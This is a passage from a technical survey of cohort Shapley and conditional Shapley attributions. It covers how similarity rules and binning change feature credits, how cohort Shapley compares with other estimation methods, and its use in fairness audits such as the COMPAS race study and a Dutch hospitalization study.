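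All features get the same credit, including any that the model never uses. At the other extreme, where every case counts as similar on every feature, each cohort is the whole data set and all credits are zero.

A single feature with too narrow a similarity rule can distort the attributions of the other features. *What makes you unique?* (Seiler, Mase and Owen, 2021) considers a table that includes a database key, a column with a different value for every case. Once the key is known, only the target case remains in the cohort, so any feature added later contributes nothing.

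In the three-feature example, the model is $x_2x_3$, $x_1$ is a copy of $x_2$, and cohort Shapley on the four cases gives credits of $(1,1,4)$. If we add a row number as a fourth feature and require exact matches on it, the row number gets all 6 units in 14 of the 24 possible orders, so its credit is 3.5. The other three features get $(0.5,0.5,1.5)$. A row number is arbitrary, so its credit comes entirely from the matching rule. Few people would include a row number on purpose, but an income recorded to the cent has almost the same effect under exact matching.

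### How a wider bin changes a ranking

This example uses eight loan applicants, one for each combination of four ages (25, 30, 35 and 50) and two income levels. The model's predicted risk, in percentage points, is 50 minus the applicant's age, plus 12 if income is low. The target is the 25-year-old with a low income, whose predicted risk is 37. The average across all eight applicants is 21.

| Ages that count as similar | Incomes that count as similar | Mean of the smallest cohort | Credit for age | Credit for income |
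|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 only | same level | 37 | 10 | 6 |
| 25–30 | same level | 34.5 | 7.5 | 6 |
| 25–35 | same level | 32 | 5 | 6 |
| all | same level | 27 | 0 | 6 |
| 25 only | same exact amount | 37 | 5 | 11 |

Widening the age bin from 25–30 to 25–35 makes income the more important feature, although the model and its predictions stay the same. It also lowers the total credit, which equals the mean of the smallest cohort minus the overall average of 21. With the widest of these three age bins, the credits add up to only 11 of the 16 points that separate the target from the average, and the other 5 points are not assigned to any feature.

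In the last row, all eight applicants have slightly different incomes, and only identical amounts match. Matching on income alone now leaves only the target in the cohort, and income's credit rises from 6 to 11. A stricter rule tends to raise the credit of the feature it applies to, because matching on that feature brings the cohort mean closer to the target's own prediction. Credits are therefore hard to compare across features unless the rules are about equally strict.

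Seiler and colleagues offer a way to measure how strict a rule is for a given target. They replace the cohort's mean prediction with a function of its size,

$$v(S)=-\log_2\frac{|C(S)|}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of cases. One unit, or bit, means that the cohort has halved. The Shapley values of this game show how much each feature narrows the cohort. In the first row of the table, age contributes 2 bits and income 1. With the 25–35 bin, age contributes only about 0.4.

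The same similarity rule can shrink some people's cohorts much more than others'. If a yes-or-no feature splits a population 90 to 10, matching on it cuts the cohort to a tenth of its size (a reduction of 3.3 bits) for someone in the minority, but only to nine tenths (0.15 bits) for someone in the majority. So people with unusual characteristics run out of comparable cases sooner.

### Why cohorts run out of cases

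A narrow rule leaves few cases to average, so the mean is noisy. A wide rule includes cases unlike the target, so the mean describes a different kind of case. More data allow narrower rules, but the number of similar cases falls quickly as features are added.

If the 506 Boston areas had independent features, each divided into ten equally full bins, matching on one feature would leave about 50 other areas, two would leave about five, and three would usually leave none. With only three bins per feature, other areas would remain in the cohort until about the sixth feature. Dependence between features makes the cohort shrink more slowly, because an area that matches on one feature is then more likely to match on the next. Even so, Seiler and colleagues cite earlier findings that just three features, date of birth, zip code and gender, uniquely identify a large fraction of US residents.

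Once only the target remains in the cohort, adding more features changes nothing. In a random order of 13 features, each feature is equally likely to be in any position, so if matching on three features usually isolates the target, a feature has about a 10 in 13 chance of coming too late to matter. The first few features in each order then receive all the credit, and since every feature is equally likely to be among them, the credits move towards the equal split of the first extreme.

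Small cohorts also give credit to irrelevant features. In a cohort of four, the target's prediction has a quarter of the weight in the cohort mean. If matching on an irrelevant feature halves the cohort, that weight rises to half, and on average the mean moves towards the target's prediction.

Mase and colleagues consider the mean of a very small cohort much better determined than a prediction for an extreme or impossible input. Their Bayesian bootstrap can measure some of the uncertainty in that mean, but it fails in the worst case, when the cohort contains only the target. Reweighting a single case does not change the mean, so the estimated uncertainty is zero.

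### How many bins to use

For guidance on how many bins to use, Mase and colleagues cite three results from related statistical problems. Gelman and Park (2009) found that splitting the data into three groups and using only the top and bottom ones approximates a regression slope with little loss of efficiency. Cochran (1968) found diminishing returns beyond five groups, though his results assume linear relationships. Neuhäuser and colleagues (2018) found diminishing returns at around ten groups in a mildly nonlinear setting. In 2020, Mase and colleagues had called the number of levels an area for future research and noted that they had used more than three.

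These results are a reasonable guide to how finely to divide one feature, but they are less useful for a method that matches on many features at once. Even the coarsest recommendation, three bins per feature, makes about 1.6 million combinations across 13 features, so most of the 506 Boston areas are alone in their smallest cohort unless the features are strongly dependent.

Choosing bins also means choosing part of the feature distribution, so the catch-22 that Kumar and colleagues describe also applies to cohort Shapley. Mase and colleagues write that the credits' dependence on the similarity rule can be an advantage but "may also be a burden".

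### Rules set by people and rules learned from data

Mase and colleagues defend the burden of choosing a similarity rule on grounds of transparency, since people can discuss the rule one feature at a time and those choices determine every conditional expectation the method needs. They argue that the alternatives either add another black box or use the predictions themselves to define similarity.

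The rival methods in the shapr package differ in how far this criticism applies to them:

| Method | How it estimates the conditional value | Can one list the comparison cases? |
|---|---|---|
| Cohort Shapley | averages the predictions of similar cases | yes |
| Kernel weighting ("empirical") | weights cases by their distance from the target on the known features | yes, with weights |
| Conditional inference trees | fits a tree for each set of known features and draws cases from the target's leaf | yes, but the rule changes with each set |
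| Neural network (vaeac) | generates values for the absent features | no |
| Regression | predicts the model's output from the known features | usually not |

The defence is strongest against the neural network and weaker against the trees, whose leaves also consist of real cases. The trees also define similarity from the features alone, without using the predictions. But Jullum and colleagues note that the method needs a separate tree for nearly all of the $2^d$ sets, and nobody could discuss thousands of trees one by one.

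Kernel weighting also starts from real cases, but it replaces their values on the known features with the target's and runs the model on the resulting hybrids. In the loan example, it would set every applicant's age to 25 once age is known, so the credits would be 10 for age and 6 for income however wide the kernel. With a very wide kernel, the method approaches the interventional value function, whereas cohort Shapley with very wide bins gives every feature zero credit. Much of cohort Shapley's sensitivity to width therefore comes from not using hybrids. However, when features are dependent, some of the hybrids in kernel weighting may be impossible. Kernel weighting can also need a separate width for each set of features, while cohort Shapley needs one threshold per feature.

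Mase and colleagues criticize the original TreeSHAP for using the model's own trees to define similarity. For a single tree, its cohort consists of the cases in all leaves compatible with the target's known values, so a feature that the tree never splits on cannot change the cohort. In the three-feature example, a tree that splits on $x_2$ and $x_3$ gives credits of $(0,3,3)$. A tree that splits on the copy $x_1$ instead of $x_2$ makes the same predictions but gives $(3,0,3)$. Neither matches the conditional credits of $(1,1,4)$, which is consistent with the warning by Jullum and colleagues that this version of TreeSHAP is often severely biased as an estimate of conditional values. The objection by Mase and colleagues is well founded here. In a model with many trees, the definition of similarity also changes from tree to tree.

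Being easy to inspect does not make a rule accurate, however. Jullum and colleagues describe a test of accuracy, proposed by Frye and colleagues, that does not require knowing the true credits. It averages

$$\bigl(f(x_i)-\hat v(S,x_i)\bigr)^2$$

over cases $i$ and sets $S$, where $\hat v$ is the estimated value function. The true conditional expectation has the lowest expected error, so a lower score suggests a better estimate. The score can rank methods but can't show how close the best one is to the truth.

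In principle, the test could also compare similarity rules, since a cohort mean is a simple prediction of $f(x_i)$ from the known features. It would have to leave the target out of its own cohort, because otherwise exact matching on distinct values would get a perfect score. Choosing a rule this way would use the model's predictions, as TreeSHAP does, but people could still read the chosen thresholds and object to them.

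Hama and colleagues' gradual version of cohort Shapley still needs a similarity rule, because the user has to decide beforehand whether each case is similar on each feature.

### Experiments with binned and recoded features

Mase and colleagues varied the threshold when counting realistic synthetic cases, but computed the Boston and Titanic credits with one set of rules per data set. More recent experiments have tested how binning affects ordinary SHAP. Their evidence is indirect because they bin the model's inputs, whereas cohort Shapley leaves the predictions alone and changes only which cases are compared.

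In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) predicted income and public health coverage from Virginia census data. In one set of experiments, they binned age and retrained the model for each binning. For some people, age moved by as many as 20 places in the feature ranking. Each category of a feature such as occupation has its own place in the ranking, which makes such large moves possible. Part of the change may accurately reflect the retrained model, which can make less use of age when it is given only a few age groups.

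In their other experiments, Hwang and colleagues kept the model fixed. For one person, replacing exact age with one of 12 equal ranges reduced the size of age's credit from 0.99 to 0.37 and its rank from first to fifth. They also searched for bin boundaries that would make age look as unimportant as possible, which mostly worked better than equal ranges. Recoding race was even more effective. In the health coverage data, merging White and Black people into one category reduced race's importance to nearly zero, while the credits still added up to the original decision for about 98% of people.

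Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, found smaller effects for typical cases. Patel trained a random forest on another census data set, kept it fixed, and replaced each person's age with the midpoint of a bin. The table shows the median change in age's KernelSHAP credit for 120 people, in percentage points of predicted probability:

| Number of bins | Bins of equal width | Bins with equal numbers of people |
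|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.15 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.09 |

Running KernelSHAP twice on unchanged data changed the credit by about 0.04 points, so all six changes exceed the noise. But the median correlation between the old and new rankings never fell below 0.979, and the top three features typically stayed the same. Patel also proves that binning age inside a fixed model gives the same KernelSHAP credits as changing the ages of the target and the background cases. Some of the change in credit therefore comes from a different input, not a flaw in the explanation.

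The two papers' results are compatible. Ordinary binning with five or ten groups may hardly change most people's rankings but change a few people's a lot. A developer who wants to hide a feature can also search for bins that hide it. Three wide bins, the fewest in the guidance for cohort Shapley, had by far the largest effect in Patel's test.

Credits can be stable even when the similarity rule is wrong. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) summarized the background data by clusters instead of drawing random cases. The credits varied less between runs but could differ sharply from those computed with the full data, because the summary changes the quantity being estimated. Wide similarity rules carry the same risk, since the widest possible rule gives credits that are always zero.

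### Matching on whole groups

In cohort Shapley, a user can add features in groups instead of one at a time. A case counts as similar on a group only if it is similar on every feature in that group. The cohort means then go into the formula for joint group values. Dividing the 13 Boston features into four groups reduces the number of cohorts from 8,192 to 16.

In the three-feature example, matching on the pair $\{x_1,x_2\}$ or on $x_3$ alone leaves two of the four cases. Both cohorts have a mean of 0, and matching on all three features gives a mean of 6, so each group gets 3 units. Matching on the second twin as well as the first removes no more cases, because any case that matches on $x_1$ also matches on $x_2$.

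Grouping reduces the number of cohorts but does not make them larger, which is a problem when the features in a group are only weakly dependent. If a group has four independent features with five equally full bins each, only one case in 625 matches the target on all of them. Among 506 areas, the first such group added would usually leave the target alone in its cohort, so all the groups would get nearly equal credit.

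A looser rule that requires only three matches out of four can help, since about 14 of the 506 areas would then count as similar on the group. But someone has to decide which mismatches are acceptable, and the rule no longer applies to each feature separately.

The user also loses the guarantee that independent groups get the same joint values under the interventional and conditional value functions. In the loan example, age and income are independent. With exact matching on age, cohort Shapley gives them the same credits as the interventional method, 10 and 6. With the 25–35 bin, it gives 5 and 6, because it conditions on an age range while the interventional method uses the target's exact age. Choosing groups well therefore does not correct for a similarity rule that is too wide.

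## Auditing a model for the influence of a feature it does not use

A model can treat two groups of people differently without taking group membership as an input, because other features carry that information. In redlining, for example, a lender that never asks about race can still turn down applicants from mostly Black neighbourhoods. Whether an audit detects this can depend on the value function. Interventional Shapley values always give zero to a feature the model does not use, while conditional ones, including those from cohort Shapley, can give it credit. Kumar and colleagues describe a dispute over whether to count such indirect influence. Adler and colleagues' 2018 work supports counting it, while Merrick and Taly in 2019 called it paradoxical to credit a feature that cannot change the model's output.

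### Race and the COMPAS score

COMPAS, a tool from Northpointe, sorts criminal defendants into ten levels of risk. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica examined its scores for defendants in Broward County, Florida. Among those who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants high risk more often than White ones, and among those who did, it had rated White defendants low risk more often.

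Race was not an input to the score, so its interventional credit is zero for every defendant, regardless of the scores. The model is also proprietary, so outsiders can't run it on hybrids to compute the credits of other features.

*Cohort Shapley value for algorithmic fairness* (Mase, Owen and Seiler, 2021) applies cohort Shapley to a model's scores alone, with race added to the features under study. A model can mislead explanations that rely on synthetic inputs by behaving differently on those inputs, and cohort Shapley prevents this by using only observed cases.

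They studied 5,278 Black and White defendants. The prediction was 1 if COMPAS placed a defendant in levels 5–10 and 0 otherwise. The outcome was 1 if police arrested the defendant again within two years. There were five features:

- race
- gender
- age: under 25, 25–45 or over 45
- prior arrests: 0, 1–3, 4–6, 7–10 or more than 10
- whether the charge was a felony

Two defendants counted as similar on a feature if they fell in the same category. The categories form 120 combinations, with an average of 44 defendants in each, so very few defendants can be alone in their smallest cohort.

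The table gives the mean credit for race in percentage points. It combines the 2021 results with the slightly revised figures for actual minus predicted reoffending that Mase and colleagues published in 2023.

| Quantity explained | Black | White | Black men | Black women | White men | White women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted to reoffend | +6.7 | −10.1 | +7.2 | +4.5 | −11.2 | −6.5 |
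| Arrested again | +3.2 | −4.8 | +3.5 | +1.4 | −5.5 | −2.3 |
| Actual minus predicted | −3.6 | +5.4 | −3.7 | −3.1 | +5.8 | +4.2 |
| False positives | +2.2 | −3.3 | +2.3 | +1.5 | −3.4 | −2.2 |
| False negatives | −1.4 | +2.1 | −1.4 | −1.5 | +2.1 | +2.0 |

Race raised the prediction for every Black defendant and lowered it for every White defendant. On average, its effect on predictions was about twice its effect on actual arrests. By this measure, Black defendants reoffended less than predicted, and White defendants reoffended more.

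Gender had a larger effect than race on actual minus predicted reoffending. The effect of gender was −8.2 points for women and +2.0 for men. Being a woman lowered the actual rate by 8.5 points but the predicted rate by only 0.2, so the score hardly reflected that women reoffended less.

The false positive row shows false positives as a share of all defendants, including those who did reoffend. When Mase and colleagues looked only at people who had not reoffended, they found a larger disadvantage for Black defendants.

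In 1,000 rounds of the Bayesian bootstrap, the mean effects on actual minus predicted reoffending differed significantly from zero for both races, and for men and women separately. Credits for individuals were much less certain. Mase and colleagues show this for the Black defendant with the most negative race credit, and acknowledge that they did not correct for having picked an extreme case.

### What a race effect means

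A race effect of +6.7 points means that learning a defendant is Black raises the cohort's average prediction by 6.7 points, averaged over everything else one might already know about the defendant. It does not show that COMPAS used race or that a defendant's race caused the score.

Suppose a score rates people as high risk if they have many prior arrests and uses nothing else. Half of the defendants are Black and half are White, and 60% of the Black defendants and 40% of the White ones have many prior arrests. For a Black defendant with many, the average prediction is 50% when nothing is known, 60% when race is known and 100% once prior arrests are known. The credits are

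$$\phi_{\text{race}}=\tfrac12(60-50)+\tfrac12(100-100)=5,$$
$$\phi_{\text{priors}}=\tfrac12(100-50)+\tfrac12(100-60)=45.$$

Race gets 5 points because it predicts the number of prior arrests. An interventional audit would give race zero and all 50 points to prior arrests. Both results are correct: the zero means that the score does not respond to race, and the 5 points mean that knowing someone's race helps predict their score.

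Sarpong and Commey report the objection that conditional values confuse association with causation. Mase and colleagues reply that they measure whether a feature's value carries information about the prediction, and do not claim to know whether a Black defendant would have received a lower score if he had been White. They agree that crediting an unused feature would give bad advice to someone who wants to qualify for a loan. But they consider such credit essential in fairness audits, because leaving race out of a model does not reliably make the model fair.

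A score that is equally reliable for both groups can produce the same pattern of effects on actual minus predicted reoffending, so these effects don't by themselves show that COMPAS exaggerates the risk for Black defendants. For example, a score might rate 60% of one group and 30% of the other as high risk, with 65% of high-risk and 30% of low-risk defendants in both groups arrested again. The actual rates would then be 51% and 40.5%. Actual minus predicted would be −9 points for the first group and +10.5 for the second, because the prediction counts everyone rated high risk, and no one else, as a reoffender. The false positive rates would also differ, at 43% and 18%.

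The long dispute over COMPAS is mainly about which measure of fairness to use. ProPublica compared error rates among people with the same outcome, while critics, including Northpointe's researchers, compared outcomes among people with the same score. When groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score generally can't give them equal results on both measures. Cohort Shapley can split either measure among features, but it can't determine which one is fair.

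### Missing features and disputed data

COMPAS uses more inputs than the Broward County data contain. Race can receive credit for any missing input that it predicts, and for differences within a category. For example, if Black defendants aged 25–45 were on average younger than White defendants in that range, race would receive some of the credit that belongs to age.

The 2021 results suggest that something like this happened. COMPAS predicted reoffending about 24.6 points more often for Black defendants than for White ones. Race received 16.8 points of this gap, prior arrests 4.0, age 3.0, the type of charge 0.7 and gender 0.1. Race's share was about two-thirds, compared with half of the 20-point gap in the example where the score used only prior arrests. The larger share suggests that race still helps predict the score after the other four features are known. Narrower age categories would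 be a simple way to test part of this explanation.

Mase and colleagues acknowledge that a missing variable could change the size or even the sign of some effects, and they draw no conclusion about whether COMPAS is fair. They also cite Rudin and colleagues, who found no evidence that the scores depend on race except through age and criminal history. According to Rudin and colleagues, a model that relied on age alone would show the same racial differences in error rates.

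The data themselves are disputed. Critics object that ProPublica studied people awaiting trial, while COMPAS is also meant for decisions about probation and parole, and they question the period over which it counted new offences. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) also finds that ProPublica applied its two-year cut-off incorrectly, and estimates that the two-year data set therefore kept 44.3% more reoffenders than it should have. This inflates the reoffending rate in the data and could change the effects on actual minus predicted reoffending, although the paper says the practical importance may be limited.

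Arrest is also an imperfect measure of reoffending. If police are more likely to arrest Black people for the same conduct, the study understates how much the score overpredicts their reoffending.

Mase and colleagues accept that the data are probably inadequate for judging COMPAS, and present the study as an illustration on a well-known benchmark. The study still shows that a feature with an interventional credit of zero can be strongly associated with a score. Explaining that association would require the missing inputs or access to the model.

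### Grouping race with its proxies

Because conditional credits depend on which features the auditor lists, an audit can understate the association with race if it also includes a proxy. Kumar and colleagues give formulas for a sensitive feature $B$, its exact copy $C$ and a third feature $A$. Without $C$, the credit of $B$ is

$$\tfrac12[v(B)-v(\emptyset)]+\tfrac12[v(AB)-v(A)].$$

With $C$ in the analysis, it falls to

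$$\tfrac13[v(B)-v(\emptyset)]+\tfrac16[v(AB)-v(A)].$$

Mase and colleagues accept that this can make a protected feature look less important than it is.

To see what grouping would do, add a zip code that perfectly matches race to the example with prior arrests. For the same Black defendant, the conditional credits are:

| Features in the audit | Race | Zip code | Prior arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
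| Race and prior arrests | 5 | not included | 45 |
| All three, separately | 3.3 | 3.3 | 43.3 |
| Race and zip code as one group | 5 for the pair | | 45 |

Grouping race with its copies restores the 5 points. This would hold for any model, because a perfect copy adds no information. A developer or auditor therefore cannot dilute the credit given to race by adding copies of it when the audit uses the group value.

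However, the pair's conditional value would be the same whether the model used race, the zip code or neither, as long as the predictions were the same. An auditor therefore can't use it to distinguish direct use of race from the use of a proxy. Dividing the 5 points with the Owen value doesn't help, since the conditional version gives each feature 2.5.

The interventional value of the pair is zero here, because the score uses neither feature. If the score used the zip code, the pair would receive credit, but so would the zip code on its own. Grouping would make the connection with race visible only because the auditor already knew that the zip code was a proxy for race.

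Most proxies are imperfect and also carry other information. Suppose the auditor groups race with prior arrests instead. A Black defendant with few prior arrests then has a group credit of −50 points, made up of +5 for race and −55 for prior arrests. The group value hides the +5 points associated with being Black, much as selective grouping can hide a feature that a model uses. The auditor can avoid this by reporting race separately as well as in the group.

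Another approach keeps the features separate but changes the orders in which they arrive. Kumar and colleagues discuss a proposal by Frye and colleagues to have causes arrive before their effects. If the auditor puts race before prior arrests, race gets 10 points instead of 5, and a perfect proxy that arrives later gets none. But the result then depends on the auditor's causal assumptions, which Kumar and colleagues regard as a significant limitation.

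### When a zero does not rule out a difference

Even a conditional credit of zero does not prove that predictions are unrelated to a protected feature. Mougan, State and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Demographic Parity*, give an example in which $x_1$ is equally likely to be −2, −1, 1 or 2, the protected feature is $z=x_1^2$, and the model uses only $x_1$. For the simplest such model, $f=x_1$, the interventional credit of $z$ is zero. The conditional credit is also zero, because the average prediction is zero both when $z=1$ and when $z=4$. But the predictions are ±1 when $z=1$ and ±2 when $z=4$, so a lender that rejected everyone with a prediction above 1.5 would reject half the people with $z=4$ and nobody with $z=1$.

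Cohort Shapley has the same blind spot because it compares averages. An auditor can partly correct this by explaining a quantity other than the prediction. For example, explaining the squared prediction gives $z$ a credit of 0.75 when $z=4$. If a lender uses a fixed threshold, the simplest choice is to explain the decision itself.

Mougan and colleagues propose a different test. They compute Shapley values for every feature except the protected one, then train a second model to predict each person's protected group from those values. If the second model does better than chance on new data, then by their definition the original model treats the groups differently. This test can reveal differences that cancel out in the prediction. For example, a model that adds two test scores may give two groups the same distribution of totals even though one group usually scores higher on the first test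 and the other on the second.

### Later audits

In *Refocusing algorithmic fairness on feature-level bias*, Parsons, Girwar and colleagues (2026) used cohort Shapley on the records of 112,872 patients of Dutch general practitioners. Of these patients, 16% had a non-Western migration background. The models predicted whether a patient would go to hospital in the following year. The main model missed 34.9% of hospitalizations among non-Western patients and 33.3% among Dutch patients.

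Parsons and colleagues computed attributions for eight groups of serious health conditions, rather than for race itself as in the COMPAS study, and compared them between the two populations. They used shapr's conditional inference trees to explain the predictions and cohort Shapley to explain the errors. Cancer was a stronger predictor of hospitalization in a model trained only on non-Western patients. The pooled model uses one weight for everyone, so one would expect cancer to account for more of the missed hospitalizations in that population, but it accounted for less.

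Parsons and colleagues suggest that lower participation in screening may lead to later diagnosis and more advanced cancer among non-Western patients. The credits cannot confirm this. Only 2.6% of non-Western patients had a cancer diagnosis, compared with 5.6% of Dutch patients, which by itself tends to reduce cancer's share of the errors. The models were also weak, and fewer than one in five patients whom the main model flagged went to hospital. They call their findings exploratory, and the audit is more useful for deciding what to investigate than for establishing a cause.

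*Shapley meets Rawls* (Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard, 2026) uses "group" in a different sense, because its players are at first groups of people, such as men and women. The method measures unfairness as the difference between the groups' Shapley values, then divides that difference among the features. On US census data, under most of the five attribution rules tested, age and weekly working hours disadvantaged women, while marital status disadvantaged men.

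Ruess (2024), in *Fairness Analysis with Shapley-Owen Effects*, proposes a measure of how much a set of protected features, such as gender and ethnicity, explains in combination beyond what the features explain separately. Despite its name, this is not the Owen value of a group, and a joint group value would also include the separate effects. The motivating case is a lawsuit by Black women that failed because the employer had hired women, all of them White. An audit of gender alone could miss such discrimination, and a joint value for gender and ethnicity could reflect it without showing that it comes from the combination.
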